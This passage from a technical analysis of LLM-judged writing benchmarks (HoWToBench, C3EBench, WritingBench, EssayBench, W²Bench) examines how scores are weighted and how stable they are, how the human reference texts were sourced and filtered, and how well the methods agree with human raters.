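| Paragraphing | Top rating of 3 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
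| **Format** | | | 1.00 | **6.50** |

The story's impression score is 7. The main text of the paper allows only 0, 5 or 10 for plot. On that scale, the story's 6 for plot would have to become a 5 or a 10, and its format score would be 6.0 or 8.5.

The last step is to average 5.95, 6.50 and 7. Feng and colleagues do this "based on the number of leaf nodes", where a leaf node is a trait at the end of a branch. They don't explain the phrase further, and it has at least two possible meanings. If each branch counts equally, the total is

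(5.95 + 6.50 + 7) / 3 = 6.48

If each branch counts in proportion to its number of traits, which is four for content, three for format and one for impression, the total is

(4 × 5.95 + 3 × 6.50 + 1 × 7) / 8 = 6.29

The main difference is that impression makes up a third of the total in the plain average but only an eighth in the weighted one.

The paper's results don't settle the question. For a sample of 50 texts, five by each tested model, Feng and colleagues report average scores of 5.82 for content, 5.77 for format and 6.76 for impression. Their plain average is 6.12, and their average weighted by number of traits is 5.92. The reported total is 5.41, but an ordinary average of the three scores can't be lower than the lowest of them. Some of the 50 texts may be completions without a format score, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since the other two scores are higher still. The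 calculation must therefore differ from the paper's description.

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, shows how a scoring tree can avoid this ambiguity. Each criterion and branch has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. If a branch has three criteria with weights of 2, 1 and 3, and a specification satisfies only the first and third, the branch scores (2 + 0 + 3) / 6 = 0.83. The same rule applies at every level up to the total.

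Completion tasks have no format branch, which also affects comparisons between task types. Impression makes up half of a completion's score in a plain average, or a fifth in an average weighted by traits. In the sample of 50 texts, impression scores were about one point higher than content and format scores. With those branch scores, a completion would get 6.29 and a guided text 6.12 in a plain average, or 6.01 and 5.92 when weighted by traits. Completion tasks may therefore get a bonus of 0.1 to 0.2 points unrelated to how well the models write.

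### Why a 6 doesn't mean "as good as the human text"

Because the human reference counts as 6 on most traits, it is tempting to read a total of 6 as a tie. Logic prevents this, since a text that equals the reference gets an 8 there. On content as a whole, a text that equals the reference on every trait gets

6 × (1 − w₃) + 8 × w₃ = 6 + 2w₃

where w₃ is the weight of logic. In the example, that is 6.4, so the model's content score of 5.95 is further behind the human text than it seems. If logic had a weight of 0.4, as it might in an argumentative essay, a tie would be 6.8. A content score of 6.5 would then be better than the human text in the story and worse in the essay.

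The high anchor also means that a text can score at most two points above the human reference on logic, compared with four on emotion. A model that writes unusually tight plots or arguments can therefore gain less from them than from equally unusual emotional depth, even if logic and emotion are weighted equally.

The format score that would tie with the human text depends on that text. A human story with good paragraphs and no headings would get 10 for paragraphing and 5 for headings, which gives 6.5 for format with the weights in the example. A story that got only 5 for paragraphing would get 5.5 for format. The method calculates neither format score because it never scores the human reference on these traits.

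This and the unclear average make it hard to tell whether the model's story beats the human one. Suppose the human story would get 6.4 for content, 6.5 for format and 6 for impression. The 6 is an assumption, since the impression prompt doesn't set a score for the human story.

| Way of averaging | Model's story | Human story |
|---|---|---|
| Each branch counts equally | 6.48 | 6.30 |
| Each branch counts by its number of traits | 6.29 | 6.39 |

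The judge gives the same ratings in both rows, but the model wins in the first and loses in the second. The totals are still useful for comparing models on the same tasks, because every model faces the same mixture of anchors. They are much less suitable for judging whether a model has reached the human level.

*Zhiyin*, another Chinese writing benchmark, has a simpler scale. A judge compares each response with one by GPT-4.1 and scores it from 0 to 10, where 5 means the two are equally good. This makes individual scores easy to interpret, but the comparison is with another model's writing, so a high score doesn't show that a text is as good as a professional's.

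### Negative weights and overlapping traits

Allowing weights below zero can push a score off the scale. Suppose that for an argumentative essay, the weighting model assigns 0.6 to logic, 0.5 to language, 0.2 to the opening and ending, and −0.3 to emotion. These weights add up to 1, as they should. An essay that gets 9 for the first three traits and 1 for emotion then has a content score of

0.6 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 11.4

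on a ten-point scale. If the writer improved the emotional side of the essay until it also got a 9, the content score would fall to 9.0.

A negative weight on emotion rewards clumsy or overblown emotion as much as restraint, because the emotion score measures how well a text conveys emotion and the judge already deducts points for exaggeration. The negative weights seem to be based on the idea that emotion can harm a rigorous argument. But a weight of zero would be enough to stop emotion from helping an essay, and the example in the prompt stays between 0 and 0.1.

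Other methods avoid the problem. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing AI research agents, also has a model set weights for each task, but limits them to between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues require non-negative weights that add up to 1. *SLR-Eval* keeps the weight positive and penalizes mistakes through the scores, giving a specification −1 on a criterion it contradicts.

Overlap between traits is probably a more common problem, because it affects every text. Style is officially part of the content branch, mainly under language and rhetoric. But the logic prompt includes consistency of style and tone, the emotion prompt rewards skillful metaphors, and the plot prompt penalizes formulaic sentences and the lack of an individual voice. A model with a flat style can therefore lose points on four traits, one of them in the format branch, and no single trait score shows how good its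 style is.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two answers to a question about longer opening hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but includes a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria. If the criteria are weighted equally, the second answer scores higher because its recommendation is counted three times.

The opening and ending show how large the effect can be in the Tree-of-Writing. Their own score has a weight of only about 10%, but the language prompt also rewards a compelling opening and a strong conclusion, and both are on the list for impression. Suppose the model rewrites the ending of its story about the widow and the score for opening and ending rises from 6 to 8. If each branch counts equally, this adds only 0.07 to the total. If the new ending also raises language and impression from 7 to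 8, the total rises by 0.52.

Some overlap is hard to avoid, since a good metaphor can improve both the language and the emotion of a scene. *DeepResearchEval* allows overlap, but if two criteria overlap substantially, the weighting model must explain how they differ and why the additional one deserves a weight. The Tree-of-Writing's weighting prompt has no such rule. It also includes only the short descriptions of the four content traits, so the model can't account for the full scoring prompts overlapping considerably.

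## Why a single score for style, content and format is unstable

If a prompt asks an LLM judge to score language, logic and emotion and give a total, but sets no weights, the judge may average the scores in one run and let one trait dominate in the next. The total can then change even if every trait score stays the same. Feng and colleagues call this negotiation inconsistency.

### How weights reverse a ranking

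Suppose a judge scores two stories about the mirror. The first has beautiful prose, but the widow's dead husband phones her on the last page without explanation, so the judge gives it 9 for language and 4 for logic. In the second, every event follows from the one before, but the prose is flat, so the judge gives it 5 for language and 7 for logic.

| Weights | Stylish story | Sound story |
|---|---|---|
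| Language 0.6, logic 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Language 0.3, logic 0.7 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

The two stories tie when language has a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43, so lowering that weight from 0.45 to 0.40 reverses their order. If one story were better on both traits, it would win under any positive weights. Unstable weights therefore matter most for texts that are strong on one trait and weak on another.

Readers can reasonably disagree about how much style matters, but a benchmark has to apply the same weights to every model's answer to an instruction. Otherwise, a model with a stylish story could lose only because the judge happened to give logic more weight when scoring it.

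### Five runs on the same texts

Feng and colleagues measured the problem in a method they call auto-planning, in which a judge picks the criteria, decides how to combine them and gives the scores, all in one response. They ran it five times. For each trait k, they divided the trait score by the total,

lₖ = sₖ / S

and then added up how far this ratio in runs 2 to 5 was from the ratio in run 1. The average sum was 0.273 for auto-planning and 0.080 for the Tree-of-Writing. The standard deviation over the five runs was 0.059 for auto-planning and 0.017 for the Tree-of-Writing. (The printed formula for it omits the division by the number of runs, but the reported figures fit together only if it is included.)

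However, the two methods' figures aren't comparable, because lₖ is the planned weight for the Tree-of-Writing but the ratio of trait score to total for auto-planning. The ratio can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose language and logic always count equally, logic gets a 6 in both runs, and language gets a 7 in one run and an 8 in the other. The ratio for language rises from 7/6.5 = 1.08 to 8/7 = 1.14. This change of almost 0.07 is about the same as auto-planning's average difference from run 1, which is 0.273 divided by four. The ratio can also stay the same when the weights change. If every trait gets a 7, the total is 7 and every ratio is 1, whatever the weights are.

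The two quantities also differ in size. If trait scores and totals are on the same scale, the ratios are close to 1, while the four content weights average 0.25 and the three format weights average 0.33. The Tree-of-Writing's weights differ from run 1 by 0.02 on average, which is 6% to 8% of a typical weight. For auto-planning, the average difference is about 7% of a typical ratio. Relative to their size, the planned weights are therefore no steadier than the ratios.

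The weights are steady enough in absolute terms, since moving 0.02 of weight from logic to language changes the stylish story's score by only 0.1 points. However, the test doesn't measure whether the Tree-of-Writing's trait scores are also steady. A fairer comparison would score the same texts five times with each method and compare how much the totals vary.

The rankings from different runs are better evidence of instability. Nine models form 36 pairs. Auto-planning's worst run put 27 pairs in the same order as human raters (a Kendall correlation of 0.50), and its best run put 30 (0.67). A judge with a detailed rubric for each genre, but no stated weights, ranged only from 29 pairs (0.61) to 30 (0.67). Fixing the criteria therefore seems to remove much of the instability, even if the judge still chooses how to combine them.

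Averaging five runs of auto-planning gave a Kendall correlation of 0.67, well below the Tree-of-Writing's 0.83. Averaging ten gave 0.61, the same as when Feng and colleagues weighted all the tree's traits equally. Averaging cancels random changes in the weights, but it can't produce weights suited to the task.

### What each branch adds

Feng and colleagues also tested totals that leave out some of the tree's branches. The table shows system-level correlations with human raters.

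| Branches used | Guided, Pearson | Guided, Kendall | Open, Pearson | Open, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Format and impression | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Content and impression | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Content only | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Format only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Impression only | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Format alone has the lowest Pearson correlation on both task types. But adding it to content and impression on guided tasks raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.85. A weak measure can improve a total if its errors differ from those of the other measures.

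On open tasks, the single impression score has a Pearson correlation of 0.90, and the full tree has 0.89. With nine models, that difference is too small to mean anything, and the tree is ahead by one pair of models on Kendall's coefficient. But the tree needs seven more trait scores and a set of weights to reach about the same result. On guided tasks, the tree does better than the impression score alone on both measures.

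Feng and colleagues conclude that removing any branch lowers the correlation. Their results don't fully support this, since dropping format leaves the Pearson correlation on open tasks at 0.89, and dropping content leaves both Kendall correlations unchanged. The paper also doesn't report a result for content and format without impression, which would show whether a sum of traits can replace an overall judgment.

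The test favors a single judgment in two ways. The human raters gave each text one overall score from 1 to 5, so the impression score is the closest match to what they did. The correlations also compare averages over 83 guided and 71 open instructions, so they don't show errors on individual texts. Splitting the judgment might help more with individual texts, but the test doesn't cover them.

Specific faults do affect some scores more than others. When Feng and colleagues repeated up to three paragraphs of a text in the wrong places, the format score fell by 0.81 points and the impression score by only 0.30. The format score is therefore more useful for finding such faults, even though it is the worst guide to overall quality.

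### How the weights vary by genre

A reversal between genres can be intended, unlike a reversal between runs, which is an error. The husband's unexplained phone call might be acceptable in a dreamlike story, but a similar gap would ruin an argumentative essay.

The content weights in HoWToBench differ by genre and are never spread evenly over the four traits. The opening and ending get about 10% in every genre, so genres differ mainly in how the other 90% is divided among language, logic and emotion. If an argumentative essay follows the example in the weighting prompt, emotion gets at most 10%, which leaves at least 80% for language and logic.

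Repeated weightings of the same instruction differ by only about 0.02 on average. In genres where the weight of logic varies much more than that, the variation probably reflects differences between instructions.

Feng and colleagues compared their planned weights with equal weights, but not with weights from writers or teachers, so their results don't show that the planned weights are right. Over all tasks, the planned weights put 33 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as human raters did, compared with 29 for equal weights. On open tasks alone, equal weights had a slightly higher Pearson correlation with human ratings (0.90, compared with 0.89 for the planned weights) but a lower Kendall correlation (0.61, compared with 0.78).

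### WritingBench: new criteria for each request

WritingBench varies the criteria instead of the weights. Wu and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric doesn't cover what is particular to a field, special requirements such as a prescribed length, or the proper use of supplied material. If a request comes with a company's financial statements, for example, a general rubric has no question about whether the report uses the right figures.

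Claude 3.7 generated five criteria for each of WritingBench's 1,000 requests. Each criterion has a name, a description and a scale with detailed levels, and human annotators check that it is reasonable. All five count equally in the total score.

Feng and colleagues list WritingBench as an example of auto-planning, but it differs from the version of auto-planning they tested. It uses the same criteria for every model that answers a request and averages the scores the same way in every run. The weighting comes earlier, from the choice of criteria. If three of the five criteria concern structure, structure makes up 60% of the score.

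To reduce costs, Wu and colleagues trained a critic, a smaller model that only scores texts. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on about 155,000 examples in which Claude 3.7 had scored texts by around 40 models. The critic receives a request, a response and one criterion, and returns a score with a reason. Because Claude wrote the criteria and supplied the training scores, any bias in them carries over to the critic.

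Wu and colleagues report 84% agreement with people for this method, compared with 67% and 58% for fixed criteria. According to an earlier version of the paper, annotators compared two models' responses to each of 300 requests and chose the better one or declared a tie.

| Criteria | Agreement, ChatGPT-4o as judge | Agreement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all requests | 69% | 65% |
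| Written by experts for each field | 40% | 59% |
| Written by a model for each request | 79% | 87% |

The critic reached 83% in that version. Experts' criteria for each field did worse than general ones, and with ChatGPT-4o as the judge they were not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three outcomes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of requests within each field. A criterion that suits most legal texts can be irrelevant to a particular one, where it only adds noise.

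The test probably makes request-specific criteria look slightly better than they are, because the annotators also had to choose according to the requirements in the request. It also provides little evidence about fiction, since only 183 of the 1,000 requests belong to literature and art, and the rest come from fields such as finance, law and advertising.

Scoring criteria separately shows that the models handle a requested style better than content, which a single total would hide. Annotators labeled each criterion as being about style, format, length or none of these. On requests with a style requirement, GPT-4o averages 6.9 over all five criteria but 8.0 on those about style, and Claude 3.7 averages 7.9 and 8.6. According to the earlier version, the remaining criteria mostly concern content, such as depth and the use of source material.

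The scale is less stable than one would expect from the agreement figures. Between the two versions, DeepSeek-R1's average fell from 8.55 to 7.70 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 7.01 to 5.05, widening the gap from 1.5 to 2.7 points. Wu and colleagues cut the number of requests from 1,239 to 1,000 and retrained the critic on three times as much data. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

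### EssayBench: more weight for advanced traits

A benchmark of 728 prompts for Chinese essays lies between a fixed rubric and request-specific criteria. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAYBENCH*, set six traits for each of four genres and order them from basic to advanced. For argumentative essays, the traits are argument, evidence, methods of argumentation, logical development, expression and conclusion. Each trait has several sub-questions, which a judge scores from 1 to 10, and the trait score is their sum. The weight of a trait depends on its depth d in the hierarchy:

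W = αᵈ

When α = 3, traits at the base have a weight of 1, traits one level up have a weight of 3, and traits two levels up have a weight of 9. A formula sets these weights, so they can't change from run to run.

Gao and colleagues call this scoring dependency-aware, but the formula only gives advanced traits more weight, without making success on them depend on the basic ones. For example, two essays might be scored on one trait at each of three levels. From basic to advanced, the careful essay gets 9, 6 and 5, and the ambitious essay gets 3, 6 and 7.

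| Weights | Careful essay | Ambitious essay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 1, 3 and 9 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The ambitious essay gets the higher score even though it fails at the basics. To make each advanced trait depend on the one below it, the scoring would need another rule, such as one that stops an advanced trait from scoring more than two points above the trait below it.

In the human test, Gao and colleagues had seven models write essays on 80 prompts, and three annotators compared each pair of essays on the same prompt. The weights slightly increased the Spearman correlation with the annotators' rankings.

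| Judge | General scoring prompt | Essay traits, no depth weights | Essay traits, depth weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.674 | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.816 |

The choice of judge matters far more than the weights. With DeepSeek-V3, the general prompt, adapted from a benchmark for ordinary Chinese chat requests, is slightly better than the detailed method. For argumentative essays, the depth weights lowered DeepSeek-V3's agreement from 0.701 to 0.670. This is probably because the judge has to answer all the sub-questions in one response, which a weaker model handles less well.

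Detailed essay traits help a strong judge tell good essays from average ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored top-ranked essays above middling ones in 79% of comparisons with the essay traits and 64% with the general prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were only 57% and 56%.

### W²Bench: rankings by requirement

Testing judges also requires knowing which text is better, and human opinions are expensive and inconsistent. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building a benchmark, W²Bench, from texts whose order they know in advance. They take a real user's writing request and add five requirements about content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 then writes five responses, one to the full request and the others to versions with one, two, three or four requirements missing. The more requirements a version lacks, the lower its response should rank when judged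 against the full request.

Ren and colleagues then have judges rank the five responses. They report Kendall's coefficient and the share of requests where the whole order is correct.

| Judge | Kendall | Whole order correct |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench's critic | 0.81 | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.85 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 0.94 | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' own 7B model | 0.95 | 78.0% |
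| Human annotators | 0.96 | 79.4% |

WritingBench's critic does worse than a prompted model of the same size. Its training was in scoring one named criterion at a time, so it may be poorly suited to ranking whole responses. Ren and colleagues trained their own model on pairs made in the same way as the test, which gives it an advantage. For each pair, training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

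where r₁ is the model's score for the response to the full request, and r₂ its score for a response to a version with requirements missing. The loss shrinks as r₁ rises above r₂. The model also came first among the judges tested when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the test responses, so its lead doesn't depend on DeepSeek-R1's writing.

The known order has weaknesses. A response can happen to meet a requirement that was left out of its instructions, for example by ending with a question. The order also treats all requirements as equally important, so a love story without the lovers, which breaks one requirement, would rank above one that breaks two by being slightly too long and having an extra paragraph. And it measures how well a response follows instructions rather than its literary quality.

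### Fixed rubrics, request-specific criteria and single verdicts

A fixed rubric lets readers compare scores across tasks and see where a model is weak. A writer who gets 9 for language and 4 for logic knows to work on the logic, regardless of how the weights rank the stories. A fixed rubric works best when the texts are similar, as with school essays in one genre. In a mixed collection, it becomes either vague or, like the experts' criteria in WritingBench's test, wrong for many of the texts. No correlation can fully justify the choice of weights either, but if a benchmark publishes the trait scores, readers can at least apply their own weights.

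Criteria written for each request work best when the request contains most of what matters, as with a contract or a report based on supplied data. They suit fiction less well, because a model has to write them before reading the story. For the mirror prompt, the criteria might be a vivid mirror, a clear emotional arc and a twist. A quiet story about a widow who is relieved to see nobody beside her could fail two of these and still be the best response.

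A single verdict can account for how traits interact, which a weighted sum can't. Flat prose is a flaw in most stories, but it may suit a narrator who is numb with grief. A judge that scores language alone would penalize that story for the flatness that conveys the emotion. A single verdict also takes few resources, and the results for impression on open tasks suggest that it can rank models about as well as a full tree. But readers can't tell from the number why a story lost, or whether the judge gave style the same weight in the next one.

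## Where the human texts come from and what they add to the score

It is more impressive for a model to match some human references than others, since a published short story is harder to match than a sample contract.

### Five Chinese websites

Feng and colleagues took their Chinese texts from five websites. They bought the official documents and crawled the other sites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored each text from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded everything below 4.

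| Website | Contents | Texts scored | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's writers' association | Fiction, prose and poetry by professional writers | 5,636 | 80% | 0.3% |
| First model-essay site | Sample contracts, plans and speeches for learners | 87,461 | 84% | 1.0% |
| Second model-essay site | More functional texts of the same kind | 13,704 | 24% | 0.5% |
| Zhejiang Publicity | Opinion articles by newspaper writers | 1,083 | 75% | 7.9% |
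| Site for official documents | Announcements and speeches by civil servants | 15,883 | 45% | 1.3% |

These counts don't match the paper's description of the sites, which gives about 30,000 texts for the first model-essay site and 10,000 for Zhejiang Publicity. About 89,500 texts passed the filter, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose 1,302 of them.

The standard a model has to meet depends on the site the human text comes from. People write sample contracts and speeches for others to copy, so these texts should be correct and conventional rather than distinctive. A model that equals one can write a good template. The model's fiction is compared with stories by professional authors, a standard much closer to what most readers would call "human-level writing".

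C3EBench uses the same Chinese sites and adds three English ones: American Rhetoric for famous speeches, a free e-book site for books, and IvyPanda for sample student essays. Feng and colleagues describe all of this as professional writing, but one of their reference passages, as abridged in the paper, begins "Human beings are social creatures. As such, socializing is a common phenomenon." An editor would probably cut the second sentence. This is only one example, but it comes from a completion task, where the reference should be among the best-written parts of the text.

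### What the filter selects for

Claude's prompt for fiction has six criteria: a tight plot, characters who grow or struggle, a clear theme, vivid language, emotional impact and originality. Longer stories should also have a clear exposition, rising action, climax and resolution. These criteria are reasonable for a conventional story, but a story in which a widow looks into the mirror, sees nobody beside her and goes back to her ironing could score badly on plot and character growth, even if its restraint is what makes it good.

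The prompt defines 3 to 4 as average and 5 as excellent. Across all genres, almost 99% of the texts that passed got a 4. On that scale, nearly all the references would be average. However, language models often give most competent work the same score, so the 4s may reflect Claude's scoring habits more than the quality of the texts.

The writers' association's site had the smallest share of texts scored 5, with 19 out of 5,636. The first model-essay site had about three times that share. This shows that a text's score from the filter is a poor guide to its literary standing. It doesn't prove that Claude scores sample contracts higher than literature in general, because each genre has its own rubric.

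Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which helped choose the references, is also one of the ten models that HoWToBench tests. It is hard to predict whether this helps or hurts its results, because the references may resemble Claude's own writing but may also be strong in the areas where Claude would otherwise stand out.

### When a model's text replaced the human one

After the filter, three experts compared each human text with responses to the same instruction by GPT-4o, GLM-4-plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experts had master's degrees in the humanities, journalism and finance, and two years' experience in the language model industry. Two of them judged each case, agreeing in 96.7% of cases, and the third decided the rest.

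In 137 of the 1,302 cases (10.5%), the experts chose one of the other three texts over the human one, and Feng and colleagues used that text as the reference instead. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the references as free of AI-generated content, which is not true of the final set.

The human text therefore won almost 90% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Back-construction gave the human text an advantage. The three models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so repeating the test with current models would probably replace more texts.

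A tie with the reference usually means that a model has matched a human writer, but on the 137 tasks with replacement references, it means that the model has matched a text the experts preferred to the human one. The average counts both kinds of tie equally, although the second is better than human level in the experts' view.

The effect on overall scores is probably small. If the stronger references lowered a model's score by a full point on all 137 tasks, its average would fall by only about 0.1. The effect on a single genre could be much larger. If all the replacements were functional texts such as contracts and letters, they would make up 38% of the 364 functional tasks. The paper doesn't break down the replacements by genre.

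All three models that supplied the candidates are also among the ten tested, so on some tasks GPT-4o's output may be compared with an earlier GPT-4o answer. A simple remedy would be to keep the human text as the reference and report separately how often a model beat it.

For C3EBench, Feng and colleagues report the same procedure with GPT-4o, GLM-4.5-plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same replacement rate of 10.5%. The second figure may not independently confirm the first. The C3EBench paper names Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its filter, yet all 25 counts in its table of filter scores are identical to HoWToBench's. Two different models would not distribute almost 124,000 texts over five scores in exactly the same way. The researchers seem to have carried over at least some figures from one paper to the other, so the two rates are best treated as a single result.

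### Could the models have read the references before?

Most of the texts come from public websites, where developers collect training data. The article about the machine bearings refers to the Communist Party congress of October 2022, and all ten models in HoWToBench came out in 2024 or later, so the article could have been in their training data. The English texts are even more likely to have been included, because famous American speeches appear on many websites and the IvyPanda essays came from a ready-made dataset on Hugging Face, where developers share data for training models.

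Memorization would matter most in completion tasks. A model that remembers the article could reproduce the story of the bearings that cost their weight in gold, and so tie with the human passage without working out what the gap required. In an open task, the summary in the instruction might remind the model of the original, but it would have to recall a whole text to gain as much.

Neither paper reports testing whether models had memorized the human texts during training, but Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In a sample of 50 model-written texts, the average BLEU score was about 25, while an exact copy of the reference would score 100, so copying of whole texts can't have been common in that sample. A model could still have reproduced a memorized argument or plot in new words, which BLEU would mostly miss. A better test would compare scores on texts published before and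 after a model's training data ends.

### Word overlap works for completion tasks

The simplest way to use a reference is to count the words it shares with a model's text. The table shows how well this ranks nine models, measured by system-level Pearson correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Completion | Guided | Open | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
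| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| BLEURT | 0.19 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.19 |
| Tree-of-Writing | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

With only nine models, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance. ROUGE-L's results on guided and open tasks, and all of BLEURT's, are therefore consistent with no relationship.

On completion tasks, BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and the Tree-of-Writing each put 30 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the human raters. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L probably do this well mainly because the surrounding text limits what a good passage can say. Any good passage for the gap in the article about innovation, including the human one, will mention imports, foreign companies and core technology. By contrast, two essays that follow the April outline, one about a law graduate at an office window and the other about a desert of sand, share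 few words, and even fewer in the same order.

The way people rated the completions may also have helped. The raters saw the human passage, which the guidelines set at 4 out of 5, and gave a 5 only to something better. The guidelines told them that other answers could be valid and that a different length was not a fault, but a 4 would still have seemed a safe score for a completion that resembled the human passage. The paper prints the guidelines only for completion tasks, so it is unclear whether the raters of guided and open texts also had the reference.

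Length could explain why ROUGE-L fails on guided tasks while BLEU-1 does moderately well. Basic ROUGE rewards coverage of the reference, and a longer text has more chances to match it. In HoWToBench, longer completions tend to get higher Tree-of-Writing scores (a correlation of 0.38), but longer guided texts tend to get lower ones (−0.18). A measure that rewards length would therefore help with completions but mislead on guided tasks. This explanation is uncertain because the paper doesn't specify which version of ROUGE-L it uses. Feng and colleagues draw the related conclusion that precision, the share of a text's words that also occur in the reference, matters more than coverage of the reference.

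A small English test with 17 instructions shows a similar pattern. ROUGE-L scored 0.85 on completion tasks, 0.34 on guided tasks and 0.48 on open ones, while Tree-of-Writing stayed between 0.82 and 0.86.

Even where overlap ranks models well, it would be a bad goal for a writer. When Feng and colleagues repeated paragraphs in the wrong places, the BLEU score rose by 4.2 points on average, perhaps because the added length reduced BLEU's penalty for short texts. Turning the texts into letters, which nobody had asked for, also raised the score slightly.

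### C3EBench: what a judge loses without the reference

An LLM judge can use a reference more flexibly, for example by rating a very different story as equally good. To find out how much this helps, Feng and colleagues chose 200 instructions from C3EBench, 50 for each task type, with nine model-written texts per instruction. Human annotators rated the texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired the texts and checked whether the judge, GPT-5.2, gave the higher score to the one people preferred. They repeated the test after removing the rubric, the list of traits or the reference from the judge's prompt.

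| Judge's prompt | Completion | Guided | Revision | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference lowers agreement the most in every column. On open tasks, agreement falls from 92% to 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On completion tasks, it falls only to 72%, perhaps because the judge still has the text around the gap, whereas on open tasks the judge has only a short instruction.

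The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but every percentage is even, as it would be with one pair for each of the 50 instructions. If so, the judge agreed with people on 46 of 50 open pairs with the reference and 28 without it, a difference too large to be luck. Agreement on completion tasks fell from 44 pairs to 36, but that drop is less certain.

The result for open tasks is hard to interpret because the published prompt for judging them doesn't mention a reference. The researchers must have used a different prompt in the test or supplied the reference in some other way.

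The 56% is also surprisingly low. In WritingBench's test, judges without any human reference agreed with people 79% and 87% of the time, even though ties were also allowed. The gap may arise because C3EBench's judge scores each text separately. Without a reference, it may give both texts in many pairs the same score, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties. If a tie counts as a disagreement, coarse scoring alone could make the judge look as if it were guessing.

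### HoWToBench: a mixed result

The results of HoWToBench's own test are much less clear. Feng and colleagues used DeepSeek and Gemini as judges, each with either a plain prompt, a detailed rubric or the Tree-of-Writing. They ran all six combinations with the human reference and with no reference. In a related test, they replaced the human reference with a text by o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3. The table shows system-level Pearson correlations with human ratings for both tests.

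| Judge and method | Human | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.477 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.585 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.451 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.607 | 0.714 |
| Gemini, plain prompt | 0.160 | 0.459 | 0.380 | 0.730 | 0.697 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.716 | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.580 | 0.423 |
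| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.723 | 0.528 | 0.552 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| Average | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.598 | 0.593 | 0.605 |

Without the human reference, four of the six correlations fall and two rise. Feng and colleagues conclude that the plain and rubric methods get worse without a reference while the Tree-of-Writing holds up. This fits every row except Gemini with a plain prompt, where the correlation rises from 0.160 to 0.697, the largest change of the six. The average correlation over all six rows is almost the same with and without the reference.

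The two benchmarks' results may still be compatible, because they measure different things. The C3EBench test counts correct decisions on single pairs of texts, while the HoWToBench test compares averages for whole models. Suppose a judge without a reference picks the better model's text in 60% of pairs. After 33 independent pairs, it will favor the better model overall almost nine times out of ten. A reference can therefore help a lot in choosing between two stories but add little to a ranking of models.

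The methods also differ in how much guidance they give the judge, and the Tree-of-Writing's detailed trait prompts provide some even without a human text. With DeepSeek as the judge, removing the reference lowers the Tree-of-Writing's result by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the plain prompt and 0.13 for the rubric.

Chance probably plays a part as well. The test used a sample of 300, presumably individual texts (about 33 per model), since human ratings exist for only 221 instructions. In the main experiment, which used all the rated texts and GPT-4o as the judge, the Tree-of-Writing's correlation was 0.93. Here it is 0.75 and 0.72 with the human reference. Differences of 0.1 between cells in the table may mean very little.

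### Does the reference have to be human?

The table doesn't support Feng and colleagues' claim that human references lead to significantly higher agreement with people than model-written ones. With DeepSeek as the judge, references by o3-mini and Claude do better than human ones under all three methods. With Gemini, human references do better under the rubric and the Tree-of-Writing, but worse under the plain prompt. Of the 18 comparisons between a human and a model-written reference, each kind does better in nine.

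DeepSeek-V3's texts are the worst references when DeepSeek is the judge, but the best of the model-written references when Gemini is the judge. A judge might treat texts from its own model family differently, but one case is not enough to establish that.

Another problem with the design is that the three models that supplied the references are among those the benchmark ranks. If Claude's text is both the reference and the text under evaluation, the judge compares it with itself and should give it about a 6. The paper doesn't mention leaving out such cases. With nine models, fixing one model's score can noticeably change a correlation.

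When a benchmark only ranks models, a reference seems to work mainly as a fixed point on the scale, and any competent text may be able to serve as that point. But the benchmark needs a human text to show whether any of the models writes as well as a person.

### Rewarding closeness to the reference

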